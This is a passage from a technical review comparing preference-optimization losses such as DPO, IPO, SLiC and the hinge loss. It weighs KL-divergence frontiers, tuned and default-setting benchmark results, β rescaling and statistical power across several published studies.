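The evidence is less clear at 6.9B. IPO's win rate hardly declined, but IPO also restrained drift best at this size, so its runs may have ended before the KL divergences at which DPO and SLiC fell. In that case, its flat curve would be no evidence of a gap. The gap would be real if some IPO runs reached those levels and kept their quality. They are most likely to have reached them at the smallest β, where all six losses had nearly the same median KL divergence in the simulated-judge sweep. Rafailov and colleagues say only that IPO's KL divergence is generally lower and report no comparison at matched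 values. Their sweep shows that IPO restrains the model more at a given β, but it leaves open whether IPO gives better summaries at a given KL divergence.

A direct test would lower IPO's β further until its runs covered the same range of KL divergence as DPO's, then compare win rates within narrow bands. It would need more than the 256 prompts used in the simulated-judge sweep, because with 256 the difference between two win rates has a standard error of more than four points. For a three-point gap to equal two standard errors, each model would need roughly 2,200 prompts. Fitting a curve through all 35 checkpoints for a loss at one size helps, but checkpoints from the same run are not independent.

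Picking the single best checkpoint would bias the comparison in IPO's favour, because its runs stay near their peak for longer and so have more chances at a lucky score. If eight checkpoints have the same true win rate and independent errors of three points, the highest measured win rate will be about four points too high on average. With three such checkpoints, it will be about two and a half points too high. Scoring every checkpoint on the same posts reduces the bias by making the errors less independent, but the safest remedy is to rescore the selected checkpoints on new posts.

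Response length complicates even a comparison at equal KL divergence. A response's KL divergence adds up over its tokens, so a model that writes longer summaries will tend to have a higher value without changing more per token. Rafailov and colleagues had DPO-trained models summarize held-out posts, then regressed the summaries' log-ratios on their length. Length explained much more of the variation at 1B than at the larger sizes. Two models with the same KL divergence may therefore differ in how much of it comes from better content and how much from length. A comparison would have to match length as well to rule this out.

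### Beside the simulated judge

In the simulated-judge sweep, models trained with the squared loss also drifted less than those trained with the logistic loss at the same large β. The Pythia results therefore contradict the sweep's finding of similar peaks only if IPO's curve is higher at matched KL divergence. Several differences between the experiments could explain why the losses looked less alike in the Pythia results.

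The range of β is a more likely cause than the task, since both experiments used summarization. The simulated-judge sweep ran from 0.01 to 100, so every loss had some runs with almost no regularization and others that barely moved from the reference model. When all the losses share the same seven values, the range of KL divergence depends on the loss, and the squared loss will tend to cover less of the high end. The simulated-judge plots also pooled two learning rates and ten checkpoints per run, which filled in more of the curve.

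The labels and the judge may also matter, because fitting a golden judge's labels closely is less risky than fitting the disagreements and mistakes in human labels. If quality starts to fall at a lower KL divergence with human labels, more runs at ordinary values of β will end up where it falls steeply. A loss that keeps the policy closer to the reference model then has a visible advantage at equal β, even if all the losses share the same frontier. The simulated-judge study also tested human labels, but this doesn't settle the question because its head-to-head comparisons used the same β for every loss.

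Model size is also consistent with the pattern. The policies in the simulated-judge sweep had about 700 million parameters, closest to the 1B Pythia model, which over-optimized quickly under all three losses. IPO's advantage was clearest in a model about ten times larger than those policies. A larger model may be able to keep each pair near IPO's target without disturbing other responses, while a small one may drift under any of the losses. This is a guess, because no experiment here varied model size while matching KL divergence.

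Tang and colleagues' later study of online and offline training gives mixed evidence on the effect of model size. Encoder-decoder models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters peaked at similar KL divergences, but the larger one reached a higher win rate. They caution that the two divergences are not strictly comparable, because each is measured from a different reference model. On Pythia, most of the benefit of size seems to come from diverging less from the reference at a given β. A developer could partly reproduce this in a small model by raising β, but the 1B model's low win rates suggest that reducing divergence alone would not make it match the larger models.

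### Tuned losses on fresh responses

Calandriello and colleagues tuned the regularization strength separately for each loss, and IPO won about 61% of comparisons against both DPO and SLiC. They trained on prompts from news articles, using a preference model trained on Reddit summaries. They chose a checkpoint for each loss by comparing all its checkpoints with one fixed model trained by reinforcement learning.

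Their best settings let us estimate whether the tuned models drifted by similar amounts. Their coefficient τ plays the role of β, and IPO's loss includes the extra half. The last two columns below give the margin at which each loss would settle if the preference model gave the better response a probability of 75% or 90%.

| Loss | Best τ | Position in the grid of five | Margin at 75% | Margin at 90% |
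| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IPO | 1 | middle | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| DPO | 5 | second highest | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| SLiC | 10 | highest | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The tuned values of τ for IPO and DPO differ by a factor of five but give nearly the same settling margins. This supports the view that each loss needs about the same effective regularization and that β has to be rescaled to provide it. It also makes IPO's win over DPO harder to dismiss as a difference in position on a single curve of win rate against KL divergence. However, the estimate assumes that training reached these margins, and Calandriello and colleagues compared the chosen checkpoints by win rate without matching their KL divergence.

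SLiC's result is less certain because its best τ was the largest value tried, and a larger one might have done better. Strongly regularized IPO runs also needed more steps to reach their best performance, so shorter training would have favoured smaller values of τ and might have changed the comparison.

Online training may explain part of IPO's advantage. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the expected update of online IPO points in the same direction as the self-play update in a game where each player maximizes the probability that its response beats the other's, minus a KL penalty. A judge that compares summaries in pairs measures nearly the same probability. Online DPO instead has the RLHF solution as a stationary point if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. IPO could therefore win online because its objective is closer to what the judge measures, and it need not win when the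 pairs are fixed.

Results from *BPO* support the same conclusion. The paper trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with each loss, both offline and on pairs generated by the current model, and used one automatic reward model to label and score everything. On Reddit summaries, offline IPO beat the human reference in 68.5% of comparisons and offline DPO in 72.0%. With pairs from the current model, IPO did better than DPO, winning 83.7% of comparisons against 77.2%.

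The offline difference is within the noise, since IPO's results had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three seeds. The online difference is much larger than the variation between seeds, which was below one point for both losses. IPO also led online on helpfulness prompts, by 94.5% to 90.6%, but trailed on harmlessness prompts, by 94.5% to 96.9%. Every loss used β = 0.1, so the experiment doesn't show how they rank at their best settings. It does suggest that Calandriello and colleagues' result is poor evidence about offline training.

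If offline IPO runs in the Pythia sweep varied as much across seeds as these did, two runs with identical settings could easily differ by five points or more, and sampling error from the 256 posts would add to that.

### Changes outside the margin function

IPO was the only margin loss in Tang and colleagues' study of online and offline training. In its offline runs, they tried β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, three learning rates, and training lengths of 4,000 and 20,000 steps. The main text gives IPO's target margin as β/2. A larger β would then weaken the regularization, which contradicts the accompanying explanation. The appendix gives the target as 1/(2β), which agrees with the explanation, so the three β values presumably correspond to targets of 5, 1 and 0.5.

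Their one change of loss, to Best-of-2, altered more than the margin function. Best-of-2 raises the probability of the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. It is a pointwise loss, which acts on one response at a time, whereas a pairwise loss depends on the gap between two. It also has no reference policy or β, so only the other settings limit the policy's drift.

With this change, offline Best-of-2 kept up with its online version on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and slightly passed it at high KL divergence. Online training stayed ahead on the two other datasets. Tang and colleagues also trained offline on a shuffled copy of the data that an online run had generated. Best-of-2 then followed the online curve closely, whereas IPO had improved little on most datasets when trained on such shuffled data. Whether an offline method can use better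 data thus seems to depend on whether its loss is pairwise or pointwise. That choice mattered more in these experiments than the choice between DPO and IPO.

Other changes can move the frontier while the margin function stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for response length when training the 2.8B Pythia model. The curve changed shape, and the corrected model had higher win rates after adjusting for length. But it fell behind the standard objective over part of the range, and over-optimization was no milder and perhaps worse. Such plots can therefore show a large enough difference in frontiers, at least for a change that alters what the loss rewards.

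*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) plots win rate against KL divergence for DPO and three variants on Anthropic's dialogue data, with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. One variant, ε-DPO, adjusts the strength of the KL penalty for each pair, and the other two update the reference policy during training. ε-DPO reached a higher peak win rate than ordinary DPO and gained more for its KL divergence than the variants that update the reference. All four methods build on DPO's logistic loss, so the improvement came from varying the penalty between pairs. Changing the margin loss also changes how strongly each pair is regularized, because the losses settle at different margins on contested and near-unanimous pairs. A different loss could therefore plausibly improve the win rate at a given KL divergence, but the ε-DPO result does not show that the squared or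 hinge loss varies regularization in a useful way.

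## Benchmark comparisons in which each loss was tuned

Developers usually choose a loss by comparing scores on standard benchmarks, and few plot a frontier first. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods, including DPO and IPO, on such benchmarks, with a separate search over settings for each. They presented the results at ICML 2026.

### Eight methods on one pipeline

In every chat experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on UltraChat, a large set of conversations, and then trained it for one epoch on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. They used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and they also trained the 3B model to summarize Reddit posts. They tried at least six values of β for each method and, for most methods, four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. The experiments took about 651 A100 GPU-days.

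The search for DPO and IPO was good but incomplete. It did not vary the stopping step, and every run lasted fewer than 600 steps. On the Llama models, it left out the lowest learning rate for these two losses because quality had fallen consistently as the rate dropped. But two of the best settings used 7 × 10⁻⁷ rather than the highest rate, which doesn't quite fit that pattern. Both losses did best at the highest rate in the grid on the 8B model and at the lowest on Mistral, so a wider search might have raised both scores.

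The eight methods differ in how they score each response as well as in the margin function. DPO, IPO, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO use the log-ratio to the reference policy. ORPO and ASFT use the log-odds of generating the response, log(π/(1 − π)), without a reference. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token, also without a reference, and trains the gap between the two responses' scores to exceed a set offset. The methods then apply a function either to the gap between the scores or to each score separately. The table gives results for the 8B model, with standard errors for AlpacaEval 2. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests, also scored by a judge model.

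| Method | Score | Loss applied to | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | ratio to reference | gap, logistic | 26.8 ± 0.8 | 19.0 |
| IPO | ratio to reference | gap, squared | 28.2 ± 0.8 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | average log-probability | gap, logistic with offset | 27.7 ± 0.8 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | odds | gap, logistic | 28.3 ± 0.7 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | ratio to reference | each score | 23.2 ± 0.8 | 17.3 |
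| NCA | ratio to reference | each score | 23.2 ± 0.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | ratio to reference | mostly each score | 23.2 ± 0.8 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | odds | each score | 20.8 ± 0.8 | 13.5 |

Only the comparison between DPO and IPO changes the margin loss while keeping the score the same. ORPO and SimPO keep DPO's logistic function but change its input, while NCA and APO-Zero keep DPO's score but don't use the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. None of the eight methods uses the hinge, the exponential or the other functions from the six-loss sweep, so within that family the benchmark can only compare IPO's squared loss with DPO's logistic loss.

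The comparison does show how much an untuned β can distort a ranking. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β and combined preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues separated the two stages and added a β to both losses. Tuning β instead of leaving it at 1 raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43.4 points, to 87.2%, and ORPO's by 7.0 points, to 90.2%. ASFT would have looked like a failed method at β = 1, but after tuning it was within about six points of the best of the eight methods.

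### DPO against IPO

DPO and IPO performed almost equally well on summarization. GPT-4o compared each model's output with reference summaries for 500 posts. DPO won 456 comparisons (91.2%) and IPO won 457 (91.4%). Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the experiment could have missed a true gap of two or three points in either direction. The task also left little room for a difference, since six of the eight methods scored between 91% and 93%.

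The chat and mathematics results are more varied. The same team trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on pairs of worked solutions, again with a separate search for each loss, and averaged the share of correct answers over six mathematics tests. They used no judge model for these tests. In the table, the figures after ± are standard errors for AlpacaEval 2 and standard deviations across four seeds for mathematics, and the figures in brackets are 95% intervals.

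| Model and measure | DPO | IPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 11.4 ± 0.6 | 11.2 ± 0.6 |
| Llama 3B, Arena-Hard | 6.8 (5.8 to 7.7) | 6.8 (5.8 to 7.9) |
| Llama 3B, MT-Bench | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.8 ± 0.8 | 28.2 ± 0.8 |
| Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | 19.0 (17.1 to 20.8) | 19.1 (17.5 to 20.6) |
| Llama 8B, MT-Bench | 5.31 | 5.22 |
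| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 30.2 ± 0.3 | 30.0 ± 0.4 |
| Qwen 14B, mathematics | 32.8 ± 0.4 | 32.3 ± 0.3 |

IPO's largest lead is 1.4 points, on AlpacaEval 2 at 8B. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of that difference is 1.1 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.9 points in DPO's favour to 3.6 in IPO's. IPO doesn't lead on either of the other two chat benchmarks at this size. The losses are level on Arena-Hard, and DPO is slightly ahead on MT-Bench, with the language model Kimi K2.5 as judge.

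Luck inflates peak scores like these, so Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged the scores from each method's three best settings. At 8B, this cut IPO's lead over DPO to 0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0 among IPO's three scores and 0.7 among DPO's. Of the four methods that use the gap between scores, ORPO had the highest single score but the lowest three-run average, so the ranking of these methods is not much help in choosing a loss.

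The mathematics result at 14B is the best evidence here of a gap favoring DPO over IPO. DPO scored half a point higher on average and led on five of the six tests. With four seeds per loss, the gap is a little over two standard errors. But the seeds seem to have varied the sampled answers rather than the training runs, in which case the true uncertainty is larger. Preference training itself had a much larger effect, raising the average from 24.0% to 32.8% with DPO and 32.3% with IPO, so IPO achieved about 94% of DPO's gain.

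Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted quality against KL divergence for the benchmark models, using the best-scoring learning rate for each β. On the 3B chat runs, the methods overlapped. At 8B, the four methods that use the gap between scores, including DPO and IPO, had a better trade-off between quality and KL divergence than the others, and this was the largest difference in the data. The analysis doesn't compare DPO with IPO at equal KL divergence, so it doesn't settle whether IPO's lower drift in the Pythia sweep came with better responses.

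### Comparing the best β

When IPO's squared loss is written as (βρ − 1)², the theory of settling margins predicts that DPO's best β is at least twice IPO's, and nearly five times IPO's when 99% of annotators agree. Gorbatovski and colleagues write IPO with a target of 1/(2β), so their IPO values must be doubled before they are compared with DPO's. They used summed log-probabilities for both losses, so the shift in β that Grinsztajn and colleagues found with averaging does not arise.

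| Set-up | Best β, DPO | Best β, IPO as printed | IPO, doubled | Ratio | Ratios the grid allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Llama 3B | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.5 to 50 |
| Chat, Llama 3B | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 5 | 0.5 to 36 |
| Chat, Llama 8B | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Chat, Mistral 7B | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.3 to 7.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 7B | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 to 10 |
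| Mathematics, Qwen 14B | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.5 to 50 |

Before the conversion, the ratios in the four Llama and Mistral set-ups are 10, 10, 3 and 5, and the two 10s look too large for the theory. The conversion halves all four ratios, to 5, 5, 1.5 and 2.5. The geometric mean over all six rows is then 2.8, about what the theory gives when 90% of annotators agree, but two of the six ratios are below the theoretical minimum of 2.

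The good average and the two low values are both weak evidence because the grids are coarse. The last column shows how far the ratio could move if each true optimum lay anywhere between the neighbouring grid points. On the 8B model, for example, IPO's grid jumps from 0.001 to 0.005, so a true optimum between them could have shown up as 0.001. Every row is compatible with both a ratio of 2.8 and a ratio of 1. The best learning rates also differed between the losses in half the set-ups, and a higher rate can partly substitute for a lower β.

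These results also call for caution because the theory describes margins after training has settled, and these chat runs may have stopped well short of that. IPO's target at β = 0.001 is a margin of 500, but in Kruzhilov's much longer runs on a different model, the average margin never got far above 150. If the 8B runs also reached 150, βρ would be 0.45 for DPO at its best β and 0.3 for IPO on the doubled scale. The logistic loss would still have 78% of its initial slope, and the squared loss 70%. Both losses would be nearly linear over the whole run, so the learning rate and the number of steps would be the main limits on the margin.

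The search may have picked values of β so small that the DPO and IPO losses had hardly begun to differ in shape. That would explain the close scores better than a match between the margins at which the two losses settle. The benchmark would then show that a developer can reach top scores without using the part of the loss where DPO and IPO disagree, but it would be weaker evidence of how they compare in longer training, where that part matters. Measuring the margins at the end of the best runs would show whether this happened.

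Raising the learning rate and lowering β both let a model drift further, so their ratio is a rough measure of effective regularization. When Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted benchmark quality against this ratio, the methods had similar curves at 3B and 8B, apart from small horizontal shifts. Models trained with losses that use a reference policy lost less quality at poor settings, but their peak quality was no higher.

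### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The largest difference in the benchmark is between the pairwise and the pointwise losses. On the 8B model, the four pairwise losses averaged 5.1 points more than the four pointwise losses on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 points more on Arena-Hard. On the 3B model, the gaps were 0.5 and 1.4 points.

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether such a grouping could be a coincidence. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. The test computes the difference between group averages for all 70 and counts how many are at least as large as the real one. The smallest possible p is 1/70, or 0.014, which occurs when only the real grouping has a difference that large. All four measures at 8B reached this minimum. At 3B, Arena-Hard and the uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate also reached it, but the length-controlled win rate gave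 0.057 and MT-Bench gave 0.443.

A value of 0.014 in this test means only that the pairwise losses took the top four places, whether they led by a tenth of a point or by seven points. The measures at one model size all come from the same eight trained models, so four results of 0.014 are not four independent confirmations. The test treats the methods as the units, so it is suitable for comparing pairwise with pointwise losses, but it cannot compare DPO with IPO because both are in the pairwise group.

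The mathematics runs add cleaner evidence. In these, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained pairwise and pointwise versions of two further scores, one from the AlphaPO method and one from a variant of DPO with a different divergence. At 14 billion parameters, the pairwise version led by 2.4 points for the AlphaPO score and by 0.9 points for the other. At 7 billion, the leads were 0.2 and 0.3 points. Whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise can therefore matter even when the score is the same, and for the AlphaPO score at 14 billion parameters it mattered several times as much as the change from DPO to IPO.

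The proposed explanation concerns prompt-level bias, where all the responses to one prompt may have high scores and all the responses to another low ones. Suppose the preferred response has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. The gap is 2, the same as for scores of 1 and −1, so a pairwise loss gives the same gradient in both cases. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, so the gradients on those scores always sum to zero.

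A pointwise loss does respond to the shared level. ASFT's loss, for instance, is

−log σ(βs_w) − log σ(−βs_l),

where s_w and s_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. With β = 1 and scores of 1 and −1, it pushes the first up and the second down with equal force. With scores of 3 and 1, it pushes the rejected response down about 15 times as hard as it pushes the preferred one up, and so tries to lower the level for the whole prompt. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that a model with limited capacity pays for this. Some of what it learns goes into removing differences between prompts, which does not help it tell a good response from a bad one.

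The effect should grow during training. For the three pointwise losses that use the reference policy, every score starts at zero, so they initially push the two responses equally in opposite directions, as DPO does. They begin to affect the shared level only once the scores have moved. A very small β or a short run would therefore make these losses behave more like pairwise ones.

Gorbatovski and colleagues built a small simulation to test the mechanism. Each of 2,000 prompts had two responses, each with a number for its quality, and a neural network with between one and eight hidden units learned to rank them. In one condition, half the prompts had a constant added to both responses' numbers. Networks ranked the responses equally well under every loss without the constant, but when it was added, the pairwise losses did better in networks with three hidden units. The difference was unclear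 with one unit and disappeared with more than four, when the networks could fit both the ranking and the added constant.

The simulation makes the mechanism plausible, but the evidence that it applies to language models is weaker. Gorbatovski and colleagues liken the one-unit network to the 3B chat model, the three-unit network to the 8B chat model and the largest networks to the 3B model on the easier summarization task. Without a separate measure of capacity, the theory can fit almost any pattern of results, because it allows the gap to be absent at low capacity, present at medium capacity and absent again at high capacity. The team did measure what share of the variation in the language models' scores lay between prompts. At 8B this share was higher for the pairwise losses, as the theory predicts, but the results were mixed in the two 3B set-ups.

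The simulation also measures how well a model ranks given responses, which earlier experiments found has little connection to the quality of what the model writes. Pointwise losses are not always worse offline, and Best-of-2 is a counterexample from Tang and colleagues' study of online and offline training. The finding is best read as applying to the pointwise losses compared here, on fixed pairs and in the middle range of difficulty.

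### How the width of a grid affects robustness

A developer with a small budget needs to know what to expect from a few attempts, which the best result after tuning doesn't show. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, therefore examined the full range of results as well as the best one. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, which is DPO with each log-ratio averaged over the response's tokens. They used one dataset about safety and helpfulness for training and prompts from another for testing, with a separate reward model as judge. The search took about 86,000 GPU-hours.

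At their best settings, DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO scored similarly. DPO's responses had a mean reward of 1.6, and the other two were within 0.05 of it. In direct comparisons, SimPO's best model beat DPO's in 51.1% of cases and lost in 47.5%, while LN-DPO and DPO were level. However, SimPO and LN-DPO reached these scores with less drift from the reference model and shorter responses. LN-DPO's KL divergence was 26% lower than DPO's, and its responses were 16% shorter.

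When Ahrabian and colleagues compared models at the 75th percentile of each search instead of the best ones, DPO fell behind, winning only 44.3% of comparisons with SimPO. They conclude that SimPO and LN-DPO are more robust than DPO to the choice of settings.

The grids may account for much of this. DPO's β ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while LN-DPO's ranged from 1 to 3.5. The generated responses averaged about 120 tokens under DPO. If the training responses were similar in length, LN-DPO's range corresponds to roughly 0.008 to 0.03 on DPO's scale, which includes only one of DPO's five values, 0.01. The other four restrain the model more strongly than any value in LN-DPO's grid. Ahrabian and colleagues report that many DPO runs failed to improve on the supervised model, which too large a β would cause. They extended each range until results levelled off or became erratic, but this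 does not make the ranges equally wide on a common scale.

SimPO had the opposite advantage because the search covered 24 combinations of its two coefficients but only five values of β for DPO, so SimPO's best score is the maximum of many more runs. All three methods use the logistic function, so none of these comparisons isolates the margin loss. The study does suggest that one loss can look easier to tune than another because its grid covers a narrower range of effective regularization.

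### Seventeen algorithms

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, ran a much broader survey at Google, with 17 algorithms and more than 3,500 training runs of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each algorithm got the same tuning budget, a grid of three values for each of three settings: the learning rate, a weight α on the KL term in the reward, and one setting specific to that algorithm. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared the best version of each algorithm with the supervised model on 200 prompts.

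| Algorithm | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpfulness and harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| GPO | 64% | 49% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

DPO and IPO tie on summaries. On helpfulness and harmlessness, DPO leads IPO by 18 points, their largest gap in any of these tuned benchmarks. The standard error of that gap is just under five points, so sampling error in the 200 prompts is an unlikely explanation, even though the judge agreed with the correct answer only about 70% of the time. Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the consistently strong algorithms, but its win rate of 51% is no improvement on the starting model.

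However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the margin loss. The DPO implementation was online, collecting new preference pairs as it trained, and Spangher and colleagues describe no such step for IPO. New pairs helped IPO much more than DPO in the summarization runs in *BPO*, so a difference in the data could account for some of the 18 points, though perhaps not all.

The meaning of β in this survey is also uncertain. The grid was 0, 0.1 and 0.5 for DPO and 0, 0.5 and 1 for IPO. In the standard DPO loss, setting β = 0 makes the loss a constant log 2, so the gradient is zero and the model cannot learn. Yet 0 was DPO's best value on both summarization tasks, one with a learned reward and one with a rule-based reward. The coefficient must therefore have multiplied something other than the margin, and Spangher and colleagues describe it as a weight on regularization towards the supervised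 model. Their sweep can't be placed on the same scale as the others, and it may not have varied the coefficient on the margin.

The other two rows, GPO and SLiC, are also hard to use. GPO is the general family that contains DPO and IPO, and the survey does not name the loss function used for the GPO scores. The coefficient tuned for SLiC was the weight on a supervised term, which suggests that the scores come from the original method with raw log-probabilities rather than the normalized hinge. SLiC's poor results are therefore little evidence about the hinge as a margin loss.

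### The same option in different code

Many published comparisons rely on shared software that makes it easy to change the loss without retuning β. For example, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the logistic, hinge and IPO losses as options for a single DPO trainer, and a developer can switch between them by changing one setting.

The documentation describes the hinge loss's β as the reciprocal of the margin, so at β = 0.1 the loss goes flat at a margin of 10. IPO in the same library averages log-probabilities over tokens, as Grinsztajn and colleagues pointed out in 2024. If its target is the original 1/(2β), then at β = 0.1 the target is an average margin of 5 per token. For two responses of 200 tokens each, that is a summed margin of 1,000, a hundred times the hinge's. A sweep with the same β grid for both losses would then regularize IPO far more weakly than the hinge at every point.

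The code for a loss can also change while its name stays the same. Argilla's practical guide *RLHF and alternatives* told readers that because of a discrepancy, they had to install TRL's main development branch to use IPO. An IPO score from that period may depend on the library version, and tuning β can't be relied on to correct an error in the loss itself. Anyone adding the missing hinge runs to a comparison like that of Gorbatovski and colleagues would need to record the library version along with the settings.

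## Benchmark comparisons at default or unequal settings

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each loss they tested but left out the hinge loss. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) included the hinge loss and 18 other alternatives to DPO, but ran every method at its published default settings.

### Twenty methods without tuning

The experiment used an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the training problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Accuracy is the share of the 1,319 test problems for which the model gave the right final answer. All the methods shared the same code, data, optimizer and learning rate, and each had five runs with different seeds.

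| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| IPO | 52.36% | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16% | 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| Hinge | 49.87% | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.945 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68% | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

Eleven of the 19 alternatives scored above DPO and eight below. With that many comparisons, chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05, so Li divided the threshold by 19, lowering it to 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it scored lower. Li concludes that changing the loss function changes scores by about one point and that developers can safely use ordinary DPO.

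### What five runs can detect

A nonsignificant result is evidence of similarity only if the experiment would probably have detected a real difference. The probability of detecting one, called power, depends on the standardized effect d, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the runs. Li states that five seeds give 80% power for d = 0.8.

With five runs per loss and an effect size of d = 0.8, the actual power is about 20%. For two groups of n runs, the t statistic is centred near d·√(n/2), which is 0.8 × √2.5 = 1.26 here. With eight degrees of freedom, it has to exceed 2.31 to be significant at the 5% level. At the corrected threshold of 0.0026, it has to exceed 4.30, and the power falls to about 2%. Reaching 80% power would take 26 runs per loss at the 5% level and about 50 at the corrected threshold.

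Li also equates an effect size of d = 0.8 with a difference of one point, but DPO's runs had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, so d = 0.8 is about 1.8 points. With five runs per loss, the power to detect a one-point difference is only about 10%, even before the correction. Power reaches 80% only for differences of about 4.6 points, or nearly 8 points after the correction.

The 95% confidence interval for hinge minus DPO runs from −3.3 to +3.5 points, so the true gap could be sizeable in either direction even though the means are nearly identical. For IPO minus DPO, the interval runs from −0.2 to +5.4 points.

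### The same β for different losses

More seeds would narrow these intervals, but the comparison would still be between losses at different regularization strengths. Li used β = 0.1 for both DPO and IPO, which gives IPO a target margin of 5 in the form of the loss Li used. At that margin, DPO's logistic loss still has 76% of its initial slope. If the hinge runs also used β = 0.1, the hinge loss kept its full slope until the margin reached 10. DPO and the hinge would then train similarly at small margins, while IPO would restrain the model much sooner. This matches the scores, where DPO and the hinge are level and IPO differs from both.

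SimPO's setting looks more clearly unsuitable. Its loss is −log σ(βM − γ), where M is the average log-probability per token of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and γ is the offset. With Li's values of β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, βM equals γ only when M = 5, where the preferred response's tokens are typically about 148 times as likely as the rejected one's. In *RePO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched β from 2 to 8 and γ from 0.3 to 1.6 for SimPO, so βM equals γ when M is between 0.04 and 0.8. At Li's setting the loss is close to a straight line over any ordinary range of M, and SimPO has no reference policy to limit how far the model moves from its starting point. The study's one significant result may therefore be due mostly to this setting.

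Li argues that tuning each variant would probably not change the conclusion. But a method can perform much worse at its default setting than when tuned, as ASFT did in Gorbatovski and colleagues' summarization runs.

### The seed fault and the reversal at 7 billion parameters

A training seed normally changes the order of the training data. In Li's framework, PyTorch's DistributedSampler set that order, but the framework never passed it the seed. The sampler used its default seed of 0 every time, so runs that were supposed to differ were identical. In a separate set of runs at 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

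The fault also affects the study of 20 methods. For twelve of them, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, yet Li reports a nonzero spread in accuracy for every method. Identical training should produce identical scores here, because the evaluation always took the model's most likely next token. It is therefore unclear what the spreads measure, which makes the p-values and confidence intervals above uncertain too.

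After correcting the fault, Li retrained 1.5-billion-parameter models with five methods, using three seeds for each. The methods included DPO and IPO but not the hinge loss.

| Runs | DPO | IPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, before the fix | 51.18% | 52.39% |
| 1.5B, corrected, mean of three | 49.08% | 52.24% |
| 1.5B, corrected, each seed | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 |
| 7B, before the fix | 83.85% | 81.35% |

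In the corrected runs, every IPO model beat every DPO model. The mean lead is 3.2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 4.8, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain it. The interval doesn't include the uncertainty from sampling the test problems. With 1,319 problems, this sampling adds a standard error of up to two points to the difference between two models, and extra seeds don't reduce it.

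At 7 billion parameters, DPO leads by 2.5 points. Li did not repeat these runs after correcting the seeds, so each score effectively comes from one data order. At the smaller size, the correction moved DPO's score by 2.1 points, nearly as much as this lead. Li also trained all of the smaller model's weights but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the 7B model. Formatting accounts for some of the lead, which shrinks to 1.9 points when the scoring accepts answers in any format.

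The reversal is a good reason not to assume that a ranking at one fixed setting holds for another model. It doesn't establish that size caused the change, or which loss would perform better after tuning. Differences in restraint could produce the same pattern. In the Pythia sweep, the smallest model drifted furthest from its reference at a given β, so a small model might benefit from IPO's tighter restraint at β = 0.1 and a larger one might not need it. This is only a guess, because Li reports no KL divergence for these runs. On three general benchmarks unrelated to the training task, the average scores of DPO and IPO differed by 0.02 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.4 at 7 billion.

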